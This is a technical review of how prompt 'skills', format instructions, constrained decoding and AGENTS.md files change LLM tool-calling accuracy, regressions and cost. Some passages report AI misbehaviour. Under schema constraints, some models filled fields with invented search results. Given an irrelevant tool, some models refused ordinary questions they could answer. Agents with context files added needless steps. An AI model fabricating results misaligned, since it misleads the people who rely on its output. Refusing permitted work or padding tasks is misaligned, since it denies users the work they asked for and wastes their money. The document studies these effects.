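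### Harm that remains after the renaming

Key names explain the 14B model's loss but few of the other losses. In the table, accuracy without a skill is in percent, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Model | No skill | Skill, standard | Skill, canonicalized | Contract, standard | Contract, canonicalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 26.0 | −2.7 | −2.7 | +19.3 | +17.7 |
| 1.7B | 50.7 | +17.7 | +17.7 | +13.3 | +12.7 |
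| 4B | 42.0 | −16.7 | −11.0 | +20.3 | −9.0 |
| 8B | 58.0 | +11.3 | +3.7 | +14.3 | +4.7 |
| 14B | 64.3 | −11.7 | −1.0 | +3.0 | −10.3 |
| 30B | 70.0 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| 32B | 77.7 | −11.3 | −13.0 | −17.0 | −17.0 |
| 235B | 80.7 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −7.7 | −7.7 |

Chen and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model and prompt, including those with skills from the two other source models. In 15 of them, the added text lowered the score by at least three points under standard scoring. Only three of those losses fell below three points after the renaming, all for the 14B model. So a wrong key was the main problem for one of the eight models.

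The skill also led the 4B model to make more unwanted calls. Even after the renaming, the skill lowered this model's score by 11.0 points, or 33 items. On items where no function fits the request, its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 17.1%. The percentages imply 70 such items, so the model made unwanted calls on 28 more of them with the skill. Key names shouldn't matter where any call is wrong, so extra calls probably account for most of the 33 lost items. The same skill had the opposite effect on the 1.7B model, whose accuracy on these items rose from 48.6% to 75.7%.

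The 32B model lost 17.0 points with the Contract prompt, which contains no procedure learned from any run. Without the prompt, the model already used the key "name" in 89% of its answers, so there was little to correct. With a shorter statement of the same format, it lost 8.0 points. Some of the harm attributed to skills may come from adding almost any instruction to a prompt that already works.

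A rise in the standard score can also hide new errors. The Contract prompt raised the 4B model's standard score from 42.0% to 62.3% but lowered its canonicalized accuracy, which is measured after renaming the keys, by 9.0 points. Renaming can only add passes, so canonicalized accuracy was at least 62.3% with the prompt and at least 71.3% without it. The prompt got the model to use the accepted key, but it also caused other errors in some calls that had been right apart from the key. The model would have scored higher with no prompt and a harness that renamed the keys.

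### The format-only control

If a skill helps because it teaches the format, a prompt that states only the format should help about as much. Chen and colleagues wrote such a prompt in a few sentences. It requires a JSON object with two keys, "name" and "arguments", forbids any others, and includes one example.

This format-only control raised the 8B model's score by 21.3 points, compared with 11.3 for the full skill. On 48 items the model was right with only one of the two, and on 39 of those it was the control. The 14B model reached 79.3% with the control and 52.7% with the skill. The control also beat the skill on all five Llama and Gemma models tested. Llama-3.1-70B, which almost never used "name" unprompted, rose from 22.3% to 87.3%, but its gain under canonicalized scoring was only 5.7 points.

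Renaming keys explains only part of the format-only prompt's gain. On the 8B model, the prompt still added 11.7 points after canonicalization, compared with 3.7 for the skill. One item about compound interest suggests why. With or without the skill, the model wrote the correct argument values but left out the function's name, which canonicalized scoring still counts as an error. With the format-only prompt, it wrote the complete call.

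The standard score is sensitive to even shorter instructions. A 14-word sentence telling the model to use the key "name" raised the 14B model's score by 12.7 points. The same sentence with "function" in place of "name" lowered it by 48.3 points, to 16.0%.

Two results fit the format explanation less well. The 1.7B model gained 17.7 points from the skill but only 2.7 from the format-only prompt, so the skill added something beyond the format. Chen and colleagues also removed every key name, brace and JSON example from the skill, and the remaining 200 or so words still raised the 8B model's score by 10.3 points and lowered the 14B model's by 10.7. These effects are nearly as large as the full skill's, so its explicit mentions of keys can't be the main cause. Ordinary advice about calling functions may change the keys that a model writes, or it may change which calls the model makes. Canonicalized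 scores for these runs would help distinguish these explanations.

The passage Chen and colleagues quote from the original skill names the correct keys, "name" and "arguments". As expected, the skill reduced the 8B model's failures caused only by the key from 29 to 6, but, puzzlingly, it raised the 14B model's from 40 to 72. A developer can't predict a skill's effect on a given model just by checking that it describes the right format.

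### Extracting the skill again from other examples

GPT-4o wrote the original skills from runs that had scored well under the standard check, which requires the accepted key. Its examples therefore contained an unusually high share of correctly formatted calls, which it could copy into the skill as advice. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-32B write a new skill from a balanced mix of high-scoring and low-scoring runs. The new skill explains how to find a function and fill in its parameters, but the passage printed in the paper doesn't mention any keys.

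With the new skill, the 8B model's gain of 11.3 points became a loss of 7.7, and the 1.7B model's gain shrank from 17.7 points to 3.3. On one look-up task, the original skill had led the 8B model to use the accepted key, "name", instead of "function". With the new skill, the model no longer used "name", although its argument values were still right.

This comparison changes both the writer and the examples, so the researchers also varied them separately. The results for the 8B model, in points relative to no skill, were:

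| Skill written by | From high-scoring runs | From balanced runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.3 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +11.0 | −7.7 |

The choice of examples seems to matter far more here than the choice of writer. But the table overstates the advantage of the high-scoring runs, because it compares the one original GPT-4o skill with the average of three balanced ones. When the researchers drew three new sets from the high-scoring runs, the resulting skills raised the 8B model's score by only 3.2 points on average. They lowered the 1.7B model's score by 6.3 points, although the original skill had given that model its largest gain. A large part of the original gains thus depended on which runs happened to be sampled.

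The 14B model was the least stable. Skills from three balanced sets changed its accuracy by +14.3, −17.3 and −8.0 points. Testing only one of these skills could have made the method that produced them look either helpful or harmful, depending on which skill was tested.

### A benchmark with a different call format

API-Bank, another test of function calling, expects each call in square brackets, with the function's name followed by its parameters in parentheses. Adding BFCL's JSON instruction lowered the share of correct calls by 19.4 to 54.8 percentage points, and the models' average fell from 50.2% with no added text to 7.5%. When a program converted the JSON calls into API-Bank's format without changing their content, the average rose to 51.0%. The models had therefore chosen calls about as well as before, but the scorer couldn't read most of them. A skill that works with one harness can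 fail in another simply because the two expect different call formats.

Chen and colleagues also extracted skills from API-Bank itself and tested them on items from separate source files. These skills raised the 8B model from 51.3% to 70.3% and the 14B model from 50.2% to 70.0%. Stating API-Bank's format had almost no effect on either model, so the format doesn't explain these gains. A hand-written prompt of the same length with general advice on calling functions did nearly as well, at 70.0% and 69.6%.

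This result is more favourable to skills than the BFCL results. Procedural advice clearly helped both models choose and fill in calls. The experiment doesn't support the idea that the advice had to come from successful runs, since a person could write an equally good version without them.

Outside function calling, a skill can also change the format of a model's output while barely affecting its content. In a check on 300 database questions, Chen and colleagues scored the models' SQL queries both exactly as written and after removing any surrounding prose or markup. With an extracted skill, the 14B model's accuracy after this cleanup barely changed, from 70.3% to 70.0%. But the share of its queries that would run exactly as written fell from 44.0% to 2.0%, because the model had started wrapping them in other text.

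### The four-layer test as a procedure

Chen and colleagues combine these checks into a test with four layers. A researcher who has measured a gain from a skill would proceed as follows:

1. Score the stored outputs again with canonicalized keys. If the gain disappears, key names caused it. If it survives, it may still come from the format, since the renaming doesn't repair missing function names or unusual structures.
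2. Run the same tasks with a format-only prompt, and with neutral or general advice of the same length as the skill. If one of these does as well as the skill, the gain is not evidence that the extracted procedure matters. It doesn't prove the procedure useless, because two different texts can reach the same score by different routes.
3. Extract the skill again from balanced examples, preferably several times. A gain that vanishes depended on the particular examples, the writer or the extraction prompt. If all three changed together, this layer can't identify which one was responsible.
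4. Try the skill on other model families and on a benchmark with a different call format. A gain that keeps its direction is good evidence for a procedure that transfers. One that doesn't may still be useful with the original model and harness.

When the researchers have no paired test, they treat changes of less than three points as neutral. They credit a gain to the procedure only if it passes the first three layers, and they claim that the procedure transfers only if the gain also passes the fourth. The 1.7B model's gain of 17.7 points held up after the renaming and exceeded the format-only control, but it did not hold up when they extracted the skill again.

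The layers are less informative about losses. Rescoring can show that a loss is due to key names, as it did for the 14B model. If a format-only prompt does similar damage, as with the 32B model, the skill's procedure is not the only possible cause. But the test doesn't identify which sentence made the 4B model call functions it should have left alone. A team that only wants its agent to work may not care much about the cause of a gain. A skill that gets the model to write readable calls is useful even if one sentence would have had the same effect.

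### How far these results carry

Most of the figures come from single runs. Paired tests on the 300 items indicate that the biggest differences between two particular prompts are unlikely to be due to chance. The tests don't measure how another skill from the same recipe would perform, and the repeated extractions suggest that it could perform very differently.

A more important limitation is that the prompt without a skill evidently didn't make clear which keys to use, so any text that specified them could produce a large gain. Chen and colleagues also ran selected models with BFCL's own prompt, which states the output format. With that prompt, the 8B and 14B Qwen models scored close to the maximum, and the skill gave them no reliable advantage. On 1,040 items, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9 points lower with the skill than without it. Gemma-3-4B was an exception, gaining 3.1 points, which the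 researchers don't explain. The very large effects therefore apply to harnesses that don't specify the format clearly.

The items are also a local selection from the second version of BFCL and include no multi-turn tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The local scorer agreed with BFCL's official checker on at least 98% of items for the main Qwen results, but for Llama-3.1-70B the official checker gave scores 7.3 to 20.3 points lower.

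Later tests show that newer models still make format errors, though at very different rates. Amit Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON that matched a schema in the prompt, without enforcing the schema. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. Each run had three steps and repeated a step after a failure. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 3.04 attempts per run, close to the minimum of three, while Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96.

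The most common fault was putting the JSON inside a code block. Of the 681 outputs with that fault, only 48.0% were valid after a program removed the markup. The rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit. A format error can therefore hide another error, which is also a reason for caution about canonicalized scoring.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared calls written as JSON with calls written as short Python programs. The Anthropic models and the newest GPT-5.6 variants did at least as well with Python. GPT-5.4-mini did worse, partly because it wrote the characters `\n` instead of an actual line break, which made any longer program fail. Neither study added skills to these models, so we still don't know how far a skill can change a current model's call format.

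### Forcing the format with schema-constrained decoding

A harness doesn't have to rely on instructions to get the right keys. With *schema-constrained decoding*, the software that runs the model converts the schema into a grammar and checks it before each token. It sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(token | text so far) ∝ p(token | text so far) × 1[the grammar allows the token]

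If the grammar requires the key "name", the model can't write "function_name", even if a skill has made that key more likely. This prevents the failure in the math.gcd example. The model can still choose the wrong function or argument values, because a wrong call can satisfy the schema.

Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured both effects on items from the fourth version of BFCL. The constraint raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls with a valid format from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Roughly two thirds of the newly valid calls were apparently still wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and their accuracy didn't change.

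A constraint can sometimes change which function the model calls. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 programming problems and a single tool, run_tests. On 22 of them, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write. A strict schema setting eliminated these calls and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. Prompt changes had not helped, and one that added a scaffold for the model's thoughts had increased the wrong calls from 23 to 59. The constraint worked so well partly because only one tool was available, whereas with ten tools it would still have allowed calls to nine wrong ones.

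Constraints can also lead a model to call a tool when it should not. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that restricting output to a list of tool names raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1% in one test. In another test, where no tool fitted the requests, the restriction lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 83.6% to 60.9%.

Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied this problem in three small Qwen3 models. The grammar allowed ten tool names and the answer "None", so the models could still decline. On English requests, accuracy at declining was lower than with free generation by 29.5 points for the 0.6B model, 26.5 for the 1.7B model and 8.8 for the 4B model. Accuracy at choosing a needed tool rose in every case. Lee describes this as a shift in the models' threshold toward naming a tool. The smaller loss at 4B suggests that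 bigger models may lose less accuracy, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Calls can be valid in format but have much worse arguments. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on calendar calls, both with the schema only in the prompt and with the decoder enforcing it. Enforcement lowered the share of calls that did the right thing by 43.5 points, to 48.0%. All calls were valid in both cases, so a harness that checks only for malformed calls would not have detected the drop.

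Studies of ordinary reasoning tasks disagree about how much of such losses the decoder causes. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that merely asking open models for a structured format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered them by a further 1.6. On arithmetic problems, Luv Verma found that asking for JSON lowered scores little or even raised them, while enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. The models and tasks differ, so the results need not contradict each other, but they are reason for a developer to test the constraint on the exact model in use.

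Where the harness applies the grammar also matters. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) constrained the agent's final reply to a JSON schema and left its tools enabled. Six open models that had called a tool in every session stopped calling tools entirely, even when the request settings required a call. GPT-5.4-mini was unaffected. The Qwen models couldn't start a call because their calls begin with a tag in angle brackets, and the reply's grammar didn't allow an angle bracket at that point.

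Some of the affected models filled the required fields with invented search results, which would look like normal output to the next program. The researchers restored the tool calls by splitting the work into two passes. The agent first uses its tools without the schema, then writes the reply with the schema but without tools. This requires an additional model call, but in their tests it brought tool use back to 100% and kept every reply valid.

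## Skills that break tasks the agent could already do

Some skills leave the format of an agent's calls intact but still make it fail tasks it used to solve. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted these failures on 486 office tasks and read the records of failed runs to find the causes. Across all their comparisons, 553 failures became successes when the agent had skills, and 324 successes became failures.

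### Gains and regressions in 18 comparisons

Of the 486 tasks, 94 are questions about figures in US Treasury bulletins, from a benchmark that *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) introduced. The other 392 come from SpreadsheetBench, where the agent edits a workbook to solve a problem posted on an Excel forum. The three agents were MiniMax-M2.7 in the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent did every task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs (486 tasks × 4 conditions × 3 agents).

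Tank and Nama extracted recurring errors from each agent's no-skill runs, then used three procedures to write skills from the same list of errors. Anthropic's procedure compares runs with and without the draft skills and keeps a skill only if a test run improved. OpenAI's writes the skills in one pass and checks only their structure. The third, which Tank and Nama wrote themselves, revises each draft against a checklist. The table gives gains and regressions for each resulting skill library.

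| Tasks and model | Pass rate without skills | Anthropic's procedure | OpenAI's procedure | Researchers' procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.1% | +14 −13 | +16 −12 | +15 −6 |
| Treasury, GPT-5.4-mini | 54.3% | +17 −15 | +11 −9 | +16 −13 |
| Treasury, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | +10 −2 | +12 −7 | +11 −4 |
| Spreadsheets, MiniMax-M2.7 | 63.3% | +62 −35 | +45 −41 | +48 −39 |
| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-mini | 65.8% | +30 −23 | +30 −27 | +28 −23 |
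| Spreadsheets, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | +59 −16 | +63 −20 | +66 −19 |

Every library broke some tasks that the agents had solved without skills. Overall, the libraries broke about 11% of such tasks and fixed about 36% of those the agents had failed. Even Anthropic's procedure, which measures each skill before keeping it, produced a library that broke 35 spreadsheet tasks for MiniMax.

The change in pass rate hides most of this because it reflects only gains minus regressions. With the library from OpenAI's procedure, MiniMax newly passed 45 of the 392 spreadsheet tasks and newly failed 41, so its pass rate rose by one percentage point. A developer who saw only that increase might conclude that the library did almost nothing, although 86 tasks had changed outcome.

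Counting gains and losses separately can also reverse a ranking. On the Treasury questions, Sonnet gained 10 tasks with the library from Anthropic's procedure, compared with 11 and 12 with the others, but that library had the best net result because Sonnet lost only two tasks with it. The abstract claims more generally that the best skills win mainly by causing fewer regressions. The table doesn't support that for spreadsheets, where the best libraries for MiniMax and Sonnet also had the most gains.

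Other benchmarks show a similar mix of gains and regressions. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillAligner*, inserted the five best-matching skills into the prompts of three models on household, shopping and search tasks. Gains outnumbered regressions in all nine combinations of model and task type, but regressions affected 5.8% to 17.9% of tasks.

The office study may overstate the gains from skills, because the skills came from errors on the same tasks used to test them. On new tasks, the skill libraries would probably fix fewer failures, but there is no obvious reason they would break fewer of the tasks the agent could already do.

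### McNemar's test on one row

McNemar's test checks whether gains outnumber regressions by more than chance would explain. It counts only the tasks whose outcome changed. If the library has no net effect, each of those tasks is equally likely to be a gain or a regression.

Take Sonnet's 10 gains and 2 regressions on the Treasury questions. The chance of getting two or fewer regressions in 12 tosses is

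(1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 = 0.0193

where 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to place zero, one and two regressions among the 12 tasks. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives p = 0.039. By the usual standard of 0.05, the improvement is significant.

But with 18 such comparisons, chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05, so Tank and Nama apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and lowers it to 0.0028. Five comparisons pass the original threshold and three pass the corrected one. All three are Sonnet's results on spreadsheets, where its pass rate rose by 11 or 12 points. They aren't independent, because they share one no-skill run.

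This exact form of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a less conservative variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Using mid-p would lower p in the example to about 0.022, still well above the corrected threshold.

Most of the 18 rows can't show on their own that skills help, but together they are stronger evidence. If skills had no effect, the no-skill run would score lowest of an agent's four runs about one time in four. It scored lowest for all three agents on both sets of tasks, which would happen by chance about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 times. So the libraries very probably helped on these tasks overall.

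McNemar's test doesn't measure how many of the 324 regressions the skills caused, because some outcomes change whenever an agent repeats the same tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), for example, two runs of MiniMax-M2.7 under the same conditions had different outcomes on 11.5% of 980 programming tasks.

### How the researchers sorted the losses

To explain the regressions, one of the two researchers compared the records of each pair of runs. The full classification covers only the 81 regressions on Treasury questions, because a wrong number in an answer is easier to trace than a wrong cell in a workbook. It distinguishes three causes:

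- **Skill-description osmosis:** The agent never opened a skill, but its answer changed. To count, the same task had to change in the same way under several libraries, or the change had to match an idea in a skill's description.
- **Grounding displacement:** The agent opened a skill and then used the wrong table, year, definition or other input, on a task where it had read the input correctly without skills.
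- **Verification displacement:** The agent opened a skill whose procedure replaced or suppressed a check that the agent would otherwise have made on its answer.

| Cause | MiniMax-M2.7 | GPT-5.4-mini | Sonnet 4.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input after opening a skill | 23 | 34 | 2 | 59 |
| Description alone | 5 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Wrong input and missing check | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
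| All regressions | 31 | 37 | 13 | 81 |

A loss counts against a skill's description only if there is some sign that the description influenced the agent, but once the agent has opened a skill, any wrong input counts against the skill, even if nothing in it led to the error. GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill on at least 99% of the Treasury questions, so nearly any figure it misread by chance would be classified as grounding displacement. Its 44 gains and 37 regressions on those questions are close enough that chance could explain many of both.

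### Descriptions of skills the agent never opens

The best-documented case in which skill descriptions alone appear to have caused an error is question UID0096, about the average customs-duty rate on dutiable goods for the fiscal years 1939 to 1941. The expected answer is 37.7%. Sonnet answered 37.708% without skills and 38.757% with each of the three libraries, although it opened no skill in any of those runs. Descriptions in two of the libraries contained the word "revised", one of those also mentioned customs, and the third library referred to a "revised figure". Tank and Nama infer that this wording led Sonnet to use a revised rate that the question did not call for.

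That is plausible, because the Treasury often revised its statistics in later bulletins, so a question can have two candidate figures. But the match to three decimals is then less impressive, because any run that picked the same revised figure would reach the same result. The three libraries also don't provide independent evidence, because they all grew out of one list of errors. Sonnet answered the question only once without skills. If it picked the right figure a quarter of the time in every condition, it would pass that one run and fail the other three on about one such question in ten.

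A spreadsheet task shows the same pattern with a different model. The model had to give "the number of the last day" in a range of dates ending on 10 January 2024. Without skills, MiniMax wrote 10, the expected answer. With each skill library, it wrote 45301, which is how Excel stores that date internally. It had not opened any skills, but one skill description in its prompt covered number and integer formats, and in all three runs its reasoning discussed serial numbers or formats. The descriptions contained no wrong value here. If they had an effect, they tipped the model toward one of two readings of an ambiguous request.

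Descriptions may also help. On spreadsheets, MiniMax opened a skill on only 5–14% of tasks and GPT-5.4-mini on at most 1%, yet about 220 of their gains came on tasks where they opened none. The researchers compare these gains with 70 regressions they attribute to descriptions, and conclude that descriptions helped more often than they hurt. But they counted gains without requiring any sign that a description had influenced the result. Counting regressions the same way would add as many as 85 that the researchers left unexplained, for a total of up to about 155. Gains would still outnumber regressions, but by much less than the researchers' comparison suggests.

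GPT-5.4-mini's spreadsheet runs mostly test the effect of skill descriptions alone, because the model almost never opened a skill. Across the three skill libraries, there were 88 gains and 73 regressions, and none of the three comparisons was close to statistically significant. These results are consistent with either a small benefit from descriptions or no effect.

An experiment with tools provides better-controlled evidence that unused text can change answers. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 general-knowledge questions, first with no tool and then with a tool on a related subject that could not answer the question. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but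 when a weather tool was available, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

The effect varied greatly between models, and GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected. The effect also differs from the one in the customs case, because the models seem to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what they were allowed to answer. Still, the questions stayed the same and only the available tool changed, so the experiment supports a causal claim that the office study alone can't support.

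The meaning of irrelevant skill text seems to matter more than its length. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) gave agents 1,000 irrelevant skills, then replaced their names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of runs in which the agent loaded no skill fell from 62.2% to 23.6%. The test used only ten tasks and three models, and it measured whether agents found the right skill, not whether they failed tasks they could already do.

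### A procedure that leads to the wrong input

Question UID0025 asks for the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and in 1946, in millions of dollars. MiniMax subtracted correctly both times, but from different figures:

- without skills: 549 − 407 = 142, the expected answer
- with the library from Anthropic's procedure: 949 − 407 = 542

In the second run, the agent had opened two skills, one for navigating documents and one for arithmetic. Tank and Nama say the navigation skill caused the error by sending the agent to the wrong figure.

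A simpler possibility is that the agent found the right cell but misread a 5 as a 9. The two figures for 1934 differ only in that digit, and the bulletins from that period are scanned paper documents. According to the main text, the skills led to a different pair of figures, but in the detailed account only one of the two changed. Repeated runs with and without the navigation skill would help settle the question.

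Skills can also help an agent read its inputs correctly. On a question about government debt falling due between 1972 and 1976, Sonnet answered −1.182 without skills and with two of the libraries. It used the right table and definition, and reached the expected −1.063, only with the library from Anthropic's procedure.

A procedure may do more harm when the agent follows only part of it. *Skill-Use* (2026) scored how closely models followed the skills they opened and compared each run with a run on the same task without a skill library. When the score was below about 0.5, the runs with skills did worse than those without. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model commits to a prescribed tool or format but doesn't carry out the rest of the procedure. For example, an agent might adopt a skill's search routine but skip its instructions for confirming the figure it finds.

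### A procedure that displaces the final check

The third cause has the least support. Three of the 81 regressions involve a missing check, and in all three the agent also used a wrong input.

One of the three is question UID0100, which asks for the average yearly growth in spending on the federal courts from 2007 to 2013, along with the slope and intercept of a fitted line. The expected answer is [2.81, 0.030, 8.706], and MiniMax returned almost exactly that without skills. With the skill library from OpenAI's procedure, it gave the growth figure as 2.87 and the other two correctly. With the library from Anthropic's procedure, it used a wrong growth figure and never reached a checked final answer. A final check might have caught the 2.87, but the published account doesn't describe one in the successful run, so it doesn't show that the skills removed a check.

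A clearer example is UID0086, which asks for an absolute percentage change. The agent answered +4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them, so the skills answer had the right size but the wrong sign. But the researchers classified this case as a wrong input.

Losing a final check could hurt an agent's accuracy. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases on average, and that their accuracy rose by 25.4 points between that solution and the final one. Skills don't seem to suppress such checks in general, though. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 528 matched sets of runs, mostly on command-line tasks. The agent failed without ever running its work to test it in 12.5% of runs without skills and 11.7% of runs with them.

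### Correct spreadsheets marked wrong

In some of the spreadsheet regressions, the agent's answer was correct but the grader marked it wrong. The grader recalculates the formulas in a workbook and compares the values with the expected ones, but its software can't evaluate several modern Excel functions. In task 10452, GPT-5.4-mini had to list the entries that begin with PK. Without skills, it used INDEX and MATCH, and all nine cells passed. With a skill library, it used AGGREGATE, and the grader read all nine cells as empty. A full spreadsheet program calculated all nine values correctly.

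Tank and Nama recalculated 663 failed outputs that contained formulas, all from runs with skills. Of these, 226 were correct, 396 were wrong, and 41 could not be evaluated even by the full program. They attribute 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions to the grader. Most of the other correct outputs presumably came from tasks the grader had failed both with and without skills.

The researchers did not publish regraded scores for the runs without skills, so the corrected results can't show how much the libraries helped. With the library from Anthropic's procedure, GPT-5.4-mini's score rises from 67.6% to 78.6% after regrading, but comparing 78.6% with its uncorrected 65.8% without skills would attribute gains from fixing the grader to the skills. In the 226 outputs, the agent's work was already correct and the test was at fault, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion that skills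 should include more checks.

### Testing descriptions and bodies separately

The study's causal claims have three weaknesses: each agent ran each task once per condition, one researcher assigned the causes without a second coder, and each model ran in only one harness. The last matters because the agents differed so much in when they opened skills. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, for example, opened one on nearly every Treasury question but on almost no spreadsheet task, and the study can't show how much of this was due to the model and how much to the harness.

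To isolate the effect of descriptions, Tank and Nama propose running every task under at least three conditions:

1. no skill library
2. descriptions only
3. descriptions, with bodies that the agent can open

The difference between the first two conditions measures the effect of having the skill descriptions in the prompt, and the difference between the last two measures the added effect of access to the skill bodies. Methods that mask a harmful skill only at retrieval can miss the first effect, because the skill's description may stay in the prompt.

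A fourth condition, with irrelevant text of the same length, would help. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) included one, adding instructions about office supplies to data-science tasks. Across 504 task-model pairs, the irrelevant text produced 14 gains and 21 regressions, while the relevant skills produced 19 gains and 23 regressions. Neither differed reliably from using no skill, so the relevant content had no detectable advantage over filler. However, Huang put whole skills into the prompt, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of descriptions.

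The design also needs many runs. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) compared a description-only version of a skill with the full one, but eight runs of each left an uncertainty of about 45 points either way. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan a larger test in *Skill Roulette*, with two models in each of four harnesses, which should help separate the two influences. One of their experiments will check whether merely having a skill available during a programming task makes the agent run tests or edit documentation without being asked. It compares a library of one skill with an empty one, so it will measure the combined effect of the description and the body.

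### From office documents to tool arguments

The study doesn't score individual tool calls in either set of office tasks, so it doesn't show whether skills led to extra or malformed ones. Its findings are most relevant to calls with wrong argument values. An agent that takes 949 from a table instead of 549 could pass that number to a payment function, and the call would still satisfy the schema.

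Huang describes a task that required filling missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The model instead followed the recommendations in the skill's notes, copying the previous value for numbers and writing "UNKNOWN" for text. The fill method and the placeholder text could each easily be an argument in a tool call. Adding a sentence that gave the task priority over the skill repaired 12 of the 23 regressions, but it also broke eight tasks that the models had passed both with and without the skill.

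These proportions are unlikely to carry over to other tasks. Treasury questions often depend on choosing among several tables, years and revisions, which helps explain why wrong inputs account for 59 of the 81 losses. In many BFCL tasks, the user states the value or an earlier call returns it, so the agent has fewer plausible figures to confuse. Wrong inputs should matter more for tools that search records with several versions of the same entry, such as an original invoice and its correction.

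## Instructions that add steps without adding successes

Extra calls, such as needless test runs, cost the user money and slow the work down even when the pass rate stays the same. They also lower call precision, but coding benchmarks rarely include the list of expected calls needed to compute it. Researchers who study coding agents usually report steps, tokens or cost instead.

### Context files in code repositories

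More than 60,000 public repositories have a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contains a description of the project and instructions for coding agents working on it. The harness puts the file into the agent's context for every task, so it works much like a skill whose body is always loaded.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested these files on 438 programming tasks. Of these, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of issues from popular Python projects. Those projects had no context files, so each agent generated one with its own set-up command. The other 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied a file. Each agent attempted each task once per condition and succeeded if its solution passed hidden tests. The table gives the success rate, average number of steps and average cost on the 138 tasks. A step is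 one interaction with the environment, such as running a command or editing a file.

| Model | No file | Developers' file | Generated file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, 40.7 steps, $1.15 | 70.3%, 45.3 steps, $1.30 | 65.2%, 46.5 steps, $1.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, 12.1 steps, $0.38 | 68.1%, 13.6 steps, $0.54 | 68.1%, 13.1 steps, $0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, 40.6 steps, $0.18 | 55.8%, 46.6 steps, $0.19 | 50.7%, 46.9 steps, $0.20 |
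| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, 31.5 steps, $0.13 | 53.6%, 32.8 steps, $0.15 | 47.1%, 34.2 steps, $0.15 |

The developers' files and the generated ones both added steps and cost for every model. On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and the generated ones lowered it by about two, but neither change was statistically significant. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered the success rate by half a point and raised cost by 20%. The cost increases were statistically significant on both sets of tasks.

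The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a context file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Some of this work was useless. GPT-5.1 mini ran several commands to find the context file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although its text was already in the prompt.

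The best evidence that particular instructions raise the cost comes from removing them. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the section on testing from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Its cost fell by 21% on the 138 tasks and by 16% on SWE-bench Lite. It solved 92 of the 138 tasks instead of 94, and its success rate on SWE-bench Lite rose by 3.4 points, but neither change was significant.

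The files may have helped so little because they mostly repeated what the agent could find in the project's own documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small code changes with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, Codex's median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and its median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. But its median total tokens, including those it read, rose by about 1%. The researchers checked a sample of 50 tasks to confirm that the agent had made real changes, but they didn't test whether the code worked.

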